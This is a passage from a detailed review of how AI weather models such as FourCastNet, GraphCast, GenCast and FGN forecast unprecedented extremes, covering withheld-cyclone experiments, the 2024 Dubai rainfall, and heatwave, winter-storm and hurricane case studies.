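Both October studies tested the 2022 version of the IFS ensemble, before ECMWF refined its grid to 9 km. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Google's earlier models that forecasts surface weather on a 0.1-degree grid and learns temperature directly from station measurements. The new model had substantially lower temperature errors than competing global models, even at stations left out of its training. The margins from 2022 may therefore not apply to the systems now in use.

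## Models trained without strong storms

The tests described so far relied on records that happened to be set after a model's training period. Researchers in the United States instead removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data, then tested the model on cyclones of that strength. The model forecast them as far too weak, but it did better when the training data still included strong cyclones from another ocean.

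On 16 April 2026, Smart Cities Dive carried an announcement from the University of Chicago and New York University that AI models often miss "gray swans", extreme events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record. The announcement publicised an article in *SIAM News*, a publication of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, in which Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues summarised earlier work. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) had already reported the main experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, which the journal *PNAS* published on 20 May 2025. The announcement lists GraphCast, GenCast and Aurora among the models the team explored, but the cyclone experiment used only Nvidia's FourCastNet.

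### Removing the strongest cyclones

FourCastNet is a transformer that predicts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps. Sun and colleagues chose it because its code was public and it takes much less computing power to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. They still needed 25 training runs, each taking about a week on four graphics processors.

They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, adjusted to sea level. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. From ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they made five training sets:

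| Version | Training data |
|---|---|
| Complete | All samples |
| Random removal | 25% of samples removed at random, but none with strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics removed, about 25% of the total |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Such samples removed only for the western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Such samples removed only for the North Atlantic |

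The random-removal version shows whether losing a quarter of the data does any harm in itself. The team trained each version five times from different random parameters, so that one unusually good or bad run could not determine the result.

Cyclone categories run from 1 to 5 and depend on wind speed, so the team translated them into pressures. In ERA5, the median Category 3 cyclone has a pressure of 987 hPa, so a limit of 988 hPa removes roughly Categories 3 to 5. The team counted a cyclone as Category 5 if it stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. That gave 20 test storms in 2018–2023, fewer than actually occurred, because ERA5's grid is too coarse to show the full depth of a cyclone's core. An average year has five to seven Category 5 cyclones.

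For each storm, the team ran all five copies of a version from 51 slightly different starting states, which makes 255 forecasts per storm, or 5,100 for the 20 storms. Some forecasts started a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, and others a day after.

### Hurricane Lee and the other test storms

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours in September 2023, and its central pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. The complete and random-removal versions forecast the rapid strengthening about a day late, and the pressure fell below 970 hPa in nearly all their forecasts. In every forecast from the version without strong cyclones, Lee weakened, then strengthened very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

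The lowest tropical pressure in that version's training data was 988 hPa. Lee's pressure fell 28 hPa below that, but the forecasts went at most 8 hPa below it. The *PNAS* paper classes the forecast storm as a moderate Category 3, and the *SIAM News* article classes it as Category 2. A forecast of either strength would not have warned people of a Category 5 hurricane.

The other storms gave the same result. When the forecasts started before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the version without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day. The predicted storm then strengthened much more slowly, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts started after the pressure had passed 988 hPa, the model predicted that the storm would weaken while the real storm was still strengthening. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was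 about to break down.

This looks much like the soft cap that Zhang and colleagues inferred from the records of 2020. The cyclone experiment gives better evidence of the cause, because the versions differed only in their training data. The random-removal version performed about as well as the complete one, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure. But the complete version also forecast the storms somewhat too weakly, even though its training data contained cyclones of similar strength. Missing examples therefore explain only part of the weakness in AI forecasts of extremes.

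The version trained without strong cyclones matched the others on the usual scores for global and tropical weather, the tracks of the test storms and the strength of Category 1 and 2 cyclones. A weather service that checked only these scores would have missed the problem.

The removal may also have taught the model, falsely, that cyclones stop strengthening near 988 hPa. Because part of the training compares forecasts with the next two steps, the team also deleted the 12 hours before each storm passed 988 hPa. If 100 cyclones reach 990 hPa and 40 of them pass 988 hPa within 12 hours, the training set keeps only the other 60, so in this data a cyclone at 990 hPa never strengthens much further. A network that learned this pattern would produce forecasts that stall near 988 hPa, even if it could extrapolate well from an unbiased sample. The historical record has no such systematic gap just below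 its most extreme storms, so the experiment probably makes extrapolation look somewhat harder than it is for a natural gray swan.

The jump was also large, from roughly Category 2 to Category 5. In their later study of rainfall in Dubai, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that neither paper rules out some extrapolation. A model that fails to forecast a cyclone 28 hPa beyond its training data may still forecast one 3 hPa beyond.

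### Why winter storms did not help

Every training set still included pressures below 988 hPa, because the team had left in winter storms from outside the tropics, which often go that low. Those storms did not help the model with tropical cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently.

A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A storm in the middle latitudes grows from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, and its winds are arranged differently. Sun and colleagues found that in the tropics, winds ten metres above the surface become much stronger as the pressure falls below 1,000 hPa. In the middle latitudes the link is much weaker, and light winds are common even at very low pressure. FourCastNet predicts from the whole pattern of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure,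 so a familiar pressure is of little help when the rest of the pattern is unfamiliar.

The team also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy the gradient-wind balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the circling wind, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a factor for the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, and the right side is the sum of the centrifugal and Coriolis effects. At 20 degrees latitude and 100 km from the centre, a wind of 40 m/s requires the pressure surface to rise outwards by about 1.8 metres per kilometre, while a wind of 20 m/s requires only about 0.5 metres per kilometre. A forecast that combined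 the steeper slope with the weaker wind would describe a storm that could not persist in that form.

ERA5's cyclones satisfy the balance at all distances from the centre. FourCastNet's violated it within about 200 km of the centre, most severely in forecasts that started from storms already below 988 hPa. The version trained with strong cyclones violated the balance about as badly as the version trained without them, although it forecast the storms' strength much better. The lack of balance is therefore a defect, but probably not the main reason the forecast storms were too weak. A model that satisfied the balance might still underestimate storms stronger than any in its training data.

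### Learning from another ocean

The two versions that each lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much better. Sun and colleagues tested each on Category 5 storms in the basin where it had no strong examples. Both versions forecast that every storm would strengthen, including those that started below 988 hPa, and many forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. The version without strong Pacific cyclones performed about as well as the complete version for three of the 13 western Pacific storms, but worse for most of the others, perhaps because it had fewer strong storms in its training data.

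The Pacific test was the harder of the two because about half of the samples with strong cyclones come from the western Pacific and only about 9% from the North Atlantic. The version without strong Atlantic cyclones was still trained on more than 90% of the strong examples, from basins where the storms have similar physics.

The group calls this kind of learning "translocation". It was surprising because the inputs implicitly indicate location, for example through the surrounding geography, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The researchers removed only the strong Atlantic hurricanes from the training data, although UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes them deleting all evidence of Atlantic hurricanes. The model could still learn from weak Atlantic cyclones how storms form and move there.

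### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

The cyclone experiment created its gray swans artificially, while the Dubai study used a natural one and models that other groups had already trained. On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, and one station in the United Arab Emirates measured 259.5 mm, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The floods caused an estimated $3 billion in insured losses.

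ERA5 shows less rain, partly because of its coarse grid. Its peak was 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 by 100 km box around the city. The highest value for the same box in 1979–2021 was 33 mm. Sun and colleagues judged the forecasts against ERA5 because the models were trained on its rainfall data.

Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast a peak of more than 50 mm. Their totals for 15–17 April were about 10% and 15% too low, respectively. Even eight days ahead, GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm, which is more than anything in the local training data. FuXi got the timing and location right five days ahead but forecast a peak of only about 25 mm. One day ahead, it forecast 44 mm, also above the local training maximum, so its low five-day peak probably came from smoothing at longer lead times rather than from the novelty of the event. ECMWF's physics-based model also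 forecast the storm well, but the study did not compare it with the AI models, so the Dubai storm is not evidence that either kind is better.

The wind and the humidity around Dubai were each near the edge of their past range, but only their combination was unprecedented. It carried an exceptional amount of moisture northwards. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the combination fell inside the rectangle of past extremes but outside the rubber band around the past values.

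GraphCast could have made its forecast by learning from weaker storms around Dubai and extending the pattern to a stronger one, which the study calls extrapolation, or by learning from equally strong storms elsewhere. The training data contained many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north with at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

To test whether GraphCast had learned from local storms or from similar storms elsewhere, the team continued its training on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours, close to Dubai's old maximum, in storms of the same type outside a box around Dubai, and left the data for Dubai unchanged. GraphCast's peak for Dubai dropped from more than 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm, though it should have changed little if the model had learned from local storms. Its wind and pressure forecasts stayed accurate, as did its global forecasts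 in 72 test cases from 2024, and its rainfall in the tropics hardly changed.

The result is strong evidence that storms elsewhere affect the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. The cap replaced examples of heavy rain with false ones in which very moist air produced only 30 mm, so even a network that had learned a sound general rule for turning moisture into rain would have unlearned it. Deleting the storms entirely and training from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a cleaner test, but the team found it too expensive for GraphCast.

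It is less certain how information gets from one region to another. The team traced which parts of the input affect GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai six hours later. Most of the influence was local, but some came from points all over the globe, along the long links of the model's mesh. For AIFS, the influence came from a band of similar latitudes. This shows that distant weather affects the forecast, but it doesn't show that the network learned from distant storms. The study also mentions a simpler explanation, which is that the network uses the same parameters everywhere, so training on a storm over Florida also changes the forecasts for Dubai.

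Sun and colleagues also examined the five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023, which peaked at about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data contained wetter ones, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. For one of the five, which struck Florida in December 2023, GraphCast forecast close to 60 mm. Because the team picked these storms for their observed rainfall, even a good model would tend to forecast them too weakly five days ahead. Without a physics-based model for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is specific to AI. Still, GraphCast's forecasts were too weak even for storms within the range of its training data, so a weak forecast of a record does not by itself show a failure to extrapolate.

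In May 2025, UChicago News reported that neural networks can't forecast events beyond the scope of their training data. In October 2026, *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, presented the more hopeful side of the research. Its longer title adds "by Learning from Other Regions". Both can be true, because an event can be unprecedented in one region even if the training data includes similar events elsewhere.

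### Beyond FourCastNet

Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same difficulty extrapolating, because those models learn in much the same way. They did not test this, and FourCastNet may be an unfavourable example. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) simulated the storm that led to the 2017 Oroville Dam crisis in California under altered climate conditions, and used a physics-based model as the reference. Two networks of the FourCastNet type lost almost all of the effect of the altered climate within 24 hours.

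StormGen, a different kind of model that generates sequences of rainfall maps, has produced more encouraging results. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes how StormGen's developers withheld 96 extreme storms from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and then generated 32 versions of each from its initial rainfall. Many of the generated storms had combinations of duration and intensity beyond the limit used for the training data. But the developers also gave StormGen a setting for extreme storms, so it did not have to predict from the weather alone that one was coming. The test shows that a network can produce storms beyond its training range, which is easier than forecasting which storms will exceed that range.

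### How much was new in the records of 2020?

The cyclone experiment and the study by Zhang and colleagues both found that AI models forecast unprecedented weather too weakly, but they tested different things:

| | Cyclone experiment | Records study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new events | Strong cyclones deleted from the training data | Records that occurred in 2018 and 2020 |
| AI models | FourCastNet, trained 25 times | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, as their developers trained them |
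| Measured quantity | Air pressure at the storm's centre | Temperature and wind near the ground |
| New compared with | The whole tropics | One grid cell in one calendar month |
| Test cases | 20 cyclones | 249,087 combinations of cell and time in 2020 |
| Comparison | The same model with other training data | HRES |

Deleting data from a model's training set makes it possible to identify the cause of a forecast failure. Natural records don't allow this, because nobody knows how well GraphCast would have forecast the same heatwave if its training data had contained a hotter one. However, the records study covers far more weather and more models, and compares them with a physics-based model on the same events. A failure on cyclone pressure also need not imply one on heat, because a cyclone's central pressure depends on a small, intense core, whereas a heatwave can cover a million square kilometres.

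The largest difference is that the records are new only for their location, while the models train on the whole globe. Sun and colleagues point out that AI models often rescale each input by its global mean and standard deviation. If both were 15 °C, a temperature of 33 °C would enter the network as 1.2 anywhere on Earth, whether it broke a record in Scotland or was normal for the season in Egypt.

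Judged by raw values alone, almost none of the 2020 records would fall outside the range of a global model's training data. None of the cold records can, because the training data include Antarctica, which is colder than any place in the test. A heat record would have to exceed the hottest desert temperature of 1979–2017, which is possible in only a few places. Few of the wind records over land can have exceeded the strongest ocean winds in the training data.

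The winter storms in the cyclone experiment show that that standard is too strict. Training on low pressure in winter storms did not help FourCastNet forecast a tropical cyclone, and a hot afternoon in Arabia may be of little help in forecasting an equally hot one in Siberia, where the soil, the winds and the height of the sun all differ. The relevant test is whether the training data contained a similar weather pattern that was at least as extreme. The number of records without such a precedent could be anywhere from almost none to all 249,087, and a local definition of a record can't narrow that range. Messori and colleagues likewise warn that the label "record-breaking" hides this difference.

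How to interpret the AI models' errors in the records study depends on whether the local records had precedents elsewhere in the training data. Zhang and colleagues took the models' one-sided errors as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes. If most of the records had precedents elsewhere, the weak forecasts would suggest that the models only partly transferred what they learned between regions, or that they smoothed the extremes, as FuXi did in Dubai. With perfect transfer, the local record would not affect the forecast. But as the margin over the local record increased, the AI models' errors grew much faster than HRES's, so transfer was probably far from perfect in these three models. AI ensembles did better on record heat, which suggests that not all AI models trained on the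 same history share this weakness.

A stricter test could search the training years for weather patterns similar to those behind each record already collected, anywhere in the world, and then score records with an equally extreme precedent separately from those without one. Sun and colleagues recommend that studies of extrapolation focus on events at or beyond the edge of the global training data. Far fewer than the 249,087 records would qualify, perhaps too few to rank the models for some kinds of weather.

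## Single heatwaves and storms, and recent hurricane seasons

Case studies of single heatwaves and storms can show which part of a forecast went wrong, but not how often a model makes that mistake. A model may, for instance, put a storm in the right place but make its winds too weak. Two models that are equally good over a hundred storms will each do better on some of them, so a single storm can't show which model is better overall.

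Researchers usually choose events that became disasters, which brings back the forecaster's dilemma. The choice may also work against HRES, because a poor official forecast can make a disaster worse, and official forecasts have long relied on physics-based models. Olivier Pasche, Jonathan Wider and colleagues, including Zhang, Zscheischler and Engelke, raise this possibility in *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* and call case studies anecdotal evidence. In their slides of May 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the evidence on extremes gives no consistent ranking, because the result often depends on the type of extreme and the event.

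### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021, the temperature in western Canada reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above the previous national record. The heatwave killed more than 1,400 people. Pasche and colleagues compared forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, the original FourCastNet and HRES. For their main error comparison, they started the AI models at 06 and 18 UTC, when ERA5 gives them no extra later observations.

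On the three hottest days, 27–29 June, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models in forecasts made up to 6.5 days ahead. It had no such advantage in the same region in the summer of 2022, which brought no extreme heatwave. Every model did badly in forecasts made more than a week ahead. The AI models' errors rose to at least three times their 2022 level, and HRES's errors rose to about twice theirs. Near Portland, each model's largest errors exceeded about 15 °C, four times the usual error of a ten-day HRES forecast.

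HRES's advantage at shorter lead times matches the result on the records of 2018 and 2020. But the old records did not appear to cap the forecasts of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. In the area where the three-day average was at least 12 °C above normal, both models underestimated the heat only slightly in the last days before it began. Pasche and colleagues caution that this shortfall may come from differences between ERA5 and HRES-fc0. Pangu-Weather's forecasts from 20 and 21 June were notably hotter than those of HRES and GraphCast, and some of its forecasts spread the extreme heat over too large an area. FourCastNet strongly underestimated the heat in forecasts that started before 24 June.

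Near Seattle and Portland, HRES had larger errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather as the heatwave ended and temperatures dropped sharply in the first days of July. A score for the whole episode would mix these errors with its better forecasts of the peak.

*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) includes the same heatwave in a public set of test events from 2020–2024 and uses weather-station measurements where possible. ECMWF's AIFS was the only AI model to beat HRES on the highest temperature at every lead time. No AI model beat HRES on the temperature of the warmest night, which matters for health because people can't cool down when nights stay hot. On days with ordinary temperatures, all the AI models did better than HRES.

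The AIFS result suggests that a newer AI model can forecast such a peak well, but AIFS may have trained on June 2021. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that recent AI models sometimes train on years that their benchmark uses for testing. If AIFS trained on that month, its success would be little evidence that it can forecast heat beyond what it trained on. The benchmark's heatwaves are also mostly milder than the heat in the records study. An event qualifies if temperatures stay above the local 85th percentile for three days, and roughly one day in seven is that warm.

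A case study can also show that a model doesn't forecast the quantity people need, which an average temperature score would not reveal. Pasche and colleagues examined the humid heatwave in South Asia in April 2023, where the danger came from heat and humidity together. None of the three AI models forecast humidity near the ground. For GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, the team substituted humidity at the 1,000 hPa pressure level, and the forecasts underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh.

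### The winter storm of February 2021

In mid-February 2021, a winter storm brought snow, freezing rain and record cold to Texas, where pipes burst and the power supply failed. Pasche and colleagues measured the cold by wind chill, which estimates how cold the air feels:

wind chill = 13.12 + 0.6215T − 11.37v^0.16 + 0.3965T × v^0.16

T is the temperature in °C and v is the wind speed in km/h. At −10 °C with a wind of 30 km/h, the wind chill is about −19.5 °C. If a model forecasts 0 °C with the same wind, the forecast wind chill is about −6.5 °C, so a 10-degree error in temperature becomes a 13-degree error in wind chill.

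All the models poorly forecast the lowest wind chill in College Station, Texas. FourCastNet's forecasts were sometimes more than 40 °C off at long lead times. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had substantially smaller errors than HRES, mainly because they forecast the temperature better. At long lead times, all four models forecast temperatures that were too high across Texas on the coldest morning, but GraphCast and Pangu-Weather came closest.

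The ranking was reversed for record cold in 2020, when HRES did best at almost all lead times. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because HRES's advantage in 2020 was an average over tens of thousands of cases and was largest at short range. The AI models' advantage in Texas comes from one storm and was clearest at long range. In the other freezes that McGovern and colleagues examined, the AI models forecast the lowest temperatures poorly at longer lead times, which suggests that they ran too warm or that the cold was hard to predict.

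Pasche and colleagues also looked at whether errors clustered by date or by starting time. A model that gets a date wrong in every forecast, whenever it started, has trouble with that day's weather, while a single forecast that is wrong on many successive dates probably started from inaccurate initial conditions. In the winter storm, the errors of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather clustered by date, while those of HRES and FourCastNet clustered more by starting time.

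Pasche and colleagues hypothesize that HRES is more sensitive to small errors in its starting state, while an AI model that can't extrapolate gets the extreme day wrong even when the forecast starts shortly before that day. They also filled gaps in the longer HRES forecasts with forecasts that began six hours earlier, which may have affected the pattern.

### Windstorms outside the tropics

Storm Ciarán hit north-western Europe in November 2023 and killed at least 16 people. Its central pressure fell by 34 hPa in 24 hours. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Andrew Charlton-Perez and colleagues compared forecasts of the storm using GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet. The table shows forecasts that started 48 hours before the strongest winds.

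| | Central pressure at 06 UTC on 2 November | Strongest wind at 00 UTC on 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF analysis | 954 hPa | 34 m/s |
| ERA5 | 954 hPa | 30 m/s |
| Physics-based forecasts | 950–953 hPa | 30–40 m/s (HRES: 36 m/s) |
| AI forecasts | 951–955 hPa | 25–26 m/s |

Although Storm Ciarán set a November record for low pressure in England, the AI models forecast its pressure at least as well as the physics-based models did. But their wind forecasts were too low. Damage is often assumed to rise with the cube of wind speed in estimates of storm losses. On that assumption, a forecast of 25.5 m/s instead of 34 m/s implies only about 42% of the damage.

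The coarse training data can't fully explain the shortfall, because the AI winds were also weaker than ERA5's. Forecasts with the physics-based model behind ERA5 did not have this problem. Charlton-Perez and colleagues traced the difference to how the AI models represented the storm's structure. The models placed the storm correctly under the high-altitude jet stream and reproduced its overall shape. But they blurred the front that wrapped around its centre, where the temperature changes sharply over a short distance, and the narrow band of strong winds beside it.

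*Evaluating the forecast skill of machine-learning weather prediction models* (Hewitt, Volonté and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same weakness in other storms. AI models smoothed the fronts in two UK windstorms and struggled with the small features that produce extreme winds.

*Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven AI models and HRES forecast 1,008 storms from October 2023 to March 2024. Most of the AI models predicted the storms' positions about as accurately as HRES for up to ten days, and AIFS and FuXi were more accurate than HRES at four to eight days. But all seven underestimated the strongest winds, while HRES had no overall wind bias.

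The AI models' errors in peak wind were 2–3 m/s six hours into the forecast. By day ten they were 4–5 m/s for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, AIFS and the second FourCastNet, and about 10 m/s for Aurora and FengWu. FuXi's error doubled at day five, when the forecast switches from one of its networks to the next. Errors were larger during strong gales, though the sample beyond three or four days was small.

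These figures use ECMWF's finer analysis as the truth. HRES started from that analysis, while the AI models started from ERA5. When Dacre and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 instead, the wind errors shrank by 1.5–3 m/s, so resolution accounts for much of the gap. The best AI models still forecast peak winds 1–1.5 m/s too low. Under the cube rule, that error underestimates the damage from a 25 m/s wind by about 12–17%. The AI forecasts also put the storms' central pressures too high, by about the same amount against either dataset.

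Most of the 1,008 storms were ordinary, since the team counted nearly every storm that lasted two days or more. AI models therefore underestimate wind speeds even in weather that resembles their training data. They also had a large bias towards weak winds for the wind records of 2020, so part of that bias is probably unrelated to the records being unprecedented.

Aurora had among the largest wind errors, but only 29% of the storms it forecast failed to match a real one, compared with 44% for HRES. Biegert and colleagues had also found that Aurora missed many wind records but raised few false alarms.

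### The path and strength of tropical cyclones

Forecasters distinguish a tropical cyclone's track, the path of its centre, from its intensity, which they usually measure by its strongest sustained wind. AI models could forecast tracks before they could forecast intensity.

DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet on northern-hemisphere cyclones from May to November 2023, using the US National Hurricane Center's rules for evaluating its own forecasts. The AI models' track errors were comparable to those of the best operational models. Adding the AI models to the center's usual combination of models cut the combination's track errors by up to 11% at the longer lead times. The official five-day track forecast had improved by about 2% a year since 2001, so an 11%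 reduction equals more than five years of improvement at that rate.

The AI models' intensity forecasts were worse than a simple statistical forecast based on the storm's recent behaviour and that of past storms. The models almost always weakened the storm, especially in the first 24 hours. But in three of more than 1,200 forecasts, the oldest model, the first FourCastNet, produced winds above 500 knots (more than 900 km/h). DeMaria and colleagues removed these cases because any forecaster would have rejected them at once.

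Good track forecasts are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate. Winds spanning hundreds of kilometres or more carry a cyclone along. Those winds can be ordinary even when the storm is exceptionally strong, and the training data contain thousands of examples of them. Intensity depends much more on the storm's small core, where the conditions of a Category 5 cyclone are rare. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a version of FourCastNet that had never trained on strong cyclones predicted their tracks as well as the other versions did, but badly underestimated their strength.

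ERA5's grid is also too coarse to show a cyclone's core in full, so a weak forecast can result from missing detail rather than a failure to extrapolate.

McGovern and colleagues compared AI and HRES forecasts of the landfalls of 98 tropical cyclones. In the Western Hemisphere, the AI models mostly beat HRES on central pressure, although they did worse at longer lead times. In the Eastern Hemisphere, all the AI models had larger wind errors than HRES. Results for the place and time of landfall were mixed. For example, GraphCast predicted Hurricane Beryl's final track fairly early, but all the AI models predicted Typhoon Yagi's early track poorly.

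### Ensembles tested on 178 cyclones

Most of these results come from deterministic models. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 in 2021–2023 and 53 in 2025. They compared GenCast, FGN and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 with the IFS ensemble. For the earlier storms, they used versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For 2025, they used FGN and the operational GenCast, which Google DeepMind had fine-tuned on HRES-fc0.

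Averaging the positions in an ensemble can mislead. If half the members send a storm west of an island and half send it east, the average track crosses the island, where no member puts it. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore turned the members' positions into a map of probability density and looked up the density p where the storm actually was. Their score is the average of

−log p

so a lower score means that the ensemble gave more probability to the right place. If one score is lower than another by d, the density was higher by a factor of e^d on average.

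| Seasons | Ensemble | Position score | Storms on which it beat the IFS ensemble | Members that contained the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 13.31 | 68% | 75% |
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 13.39 | 58% | 74% |
| 2021–2023 | IFS ensemble | 13.49 | – | 72% |
| 2025 | FGN | 12.13 | about 90% | 79% |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational | 12.55 | 78% | 78% |
| 2025 | IFS ensemble | 13.06 | – | 66% |

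In 2025, FGN gave the true position about 2.5 times as much probability density as the IFS ensemble, even though the IFS ensemble was by then running on its finer 9 km grid. GenCast's advantage in the earlier seasons was only about 20%. The IFS ensemble had the worst average position score in every category of storm strength in 2025, so FGN's lead did not come only from weak storms.

The scores cover only storms for which each model had at least ten members with a recognisable storm at five or more times, which left 106 of the earlier storms and 41 of those in 2025. They exclude members in which the storm disappeared or never formed. The study also didn't check how often the ensembles forecast cyclones that never happened. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which a US physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the AI ensembles tested.

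The AI models' advantage in 2025 extended to the wind field around the storms. To test the location of strong winds separately from their strength, the team marked the windiest tenth of the area around each storm, using a separate cut-off for each model and for HRES-fc0, so a model with winds that were uniformly 20% too weak could still get a perfect score. FGN placed the strong winds best at nearly all lead times, followed by GenCast and then the IFS ensemble.

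FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds relative to HRES-fc0 at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS ensemble's bias stayed within 10%. Fine-tuning on HRES-fc0 had not removed this bias from the AI models, and their storms' winds and pressures remained closer to ERA5's than to HRES-fc0's. The average peak wind in HRES-fc0 was only 19.5 m/s, well below the hurricane threshold of about 33 m/s, because the forecasts also covered days when the storms were forming or fading. The averages are therefore weak evidence about how the models handle a Category 5 storm at its height.

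In the forecast storms, lower pressure went with stronger wind almost as closely in FGN and GenCast as in HRES-fc0, with rank correlations of −0.83, −0.84 and −0.88 respectively. The correlation measures only whether a model's stronger storms have lower pressures, not whether the wind is right for a given pressure. Rice University researchers used a stricter test based on gradient-wind balance. According to Rice's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, many storms from AI models looked convincing but did not always satisfy physical constraints.

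Weak winds may be easier to correct than badly placed storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026), an article for ECMWF, describes a way to adjust a storm's intensity after the forecast is made. The related paper *AIFS-TC* (2026) presents the correction as competitive with the best operational systems. If so, the original forecasts contain useful information about a storm's strength even when their winds are too weak. But a correction that learns from past storms may itself work poorly on a storm stronger than any of them.

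### DeepMind's cyclone model in the Atlantic

Google DeepMind launched an experimental model for tropical cyclones in June 2025. Tom Andersson, a research engineer on the project, told Fortune (2025) that experts had considered AI models too unreliable to use for predicting storm intensity. DeepMind trained the new model on reconstructed past weather and a database of cyclones' tracks, intensity and size. According to *Google’s AI model just nailed the forecast for the strongest Atlantic storm*, the model was at least as accurate as physics-based methods on track and intensity in the company's internal tests.

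The researchers published their results in *Nature* in August 2026. Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) reports state-of-the-art accuracy for track, intensity and wind structure, and describes the gain as equal to about a decade of progress in meteorology. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports up to an extra day of warning.

These results seem to conflict with the weak winds that Chalumeau and colleagues found in FGN (WeatherNext 2). The training data probably explain much of the difference. Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind from FGN's gridded weather maps, but the cyclone model also learned from records of storm intensity, so the coarse grid does not necessarily limit its estimate of the strongest wind.

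In its first season, the model had an early success in forecasting the strongest Atlantic storm of 2025 up to that point. One storm can't establish how often it would do so well. Comparing whole seasons of its forecasts with the National Hurricane Center's official ones, separately for track and intensity, would provide better evidence.

The official forecast is a high standard because experienced forecasters produce it after consulting many models. Those models may include DeepMind's, since Google planned to work with the center. Even if the two forecasts tied, the center might have done worse without DeepMind's model.

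A season's average can also hide poor forecasts of the few storms that strengthen fastest, so those would have to be scored separately. Even forecasting those storms well would be limited evidence that a model can extrapolate, because it may have seen similar storms in training. Five to seven cyclones reach Category 5 worldwide each year, so the record since 1979 contains more than 200, and a model can learn about Atlantic hurricanes from cyclones in other oceans.

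## Why AI forecasts of records come out too weak

The weak forecasts of records in 2018 and 2020 have four main explanations. Neural networks may fail outside their training range, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. But the AI models' winds were also too weak in ordinary winter storms, so other factors can weaken a forecast too. Networks trained on squared error forecast an average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. HRES may look better on heat because it forecasts heat records too often. Finally, the data used as the truth may be closer to one model than to another.

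### Neural networks outside their training range

A neural network learns a rule from examples, and training does not test the rule where there are no examples. In their May 2026 slides, Zhang and colleagues show networks that learned a curve from inputs between −2 and 2. All of them fit the examples almost perfectly but behave arbitrarily outside that range. The same problem has appeared in image classification, protein research and language models.

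Zhang and colleagues argue that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which contain no physical laws, essentially interpolate between the weather patterns of 1979–2017. HRES uses the same equations whether the temperature reaches 39 °C or 44 °C. Engelke says in heise online's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models* that this keeps its predictions reliable in states that nobody has yet observed. That is a little too strong, because HRES only estimates the effects of clouds and turbulence, and its developers can check those estimates only against past weather.

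The proposed soft cap can be written as

forecast = old record + c × exceedance

bias = −(1 − c) × exceedance

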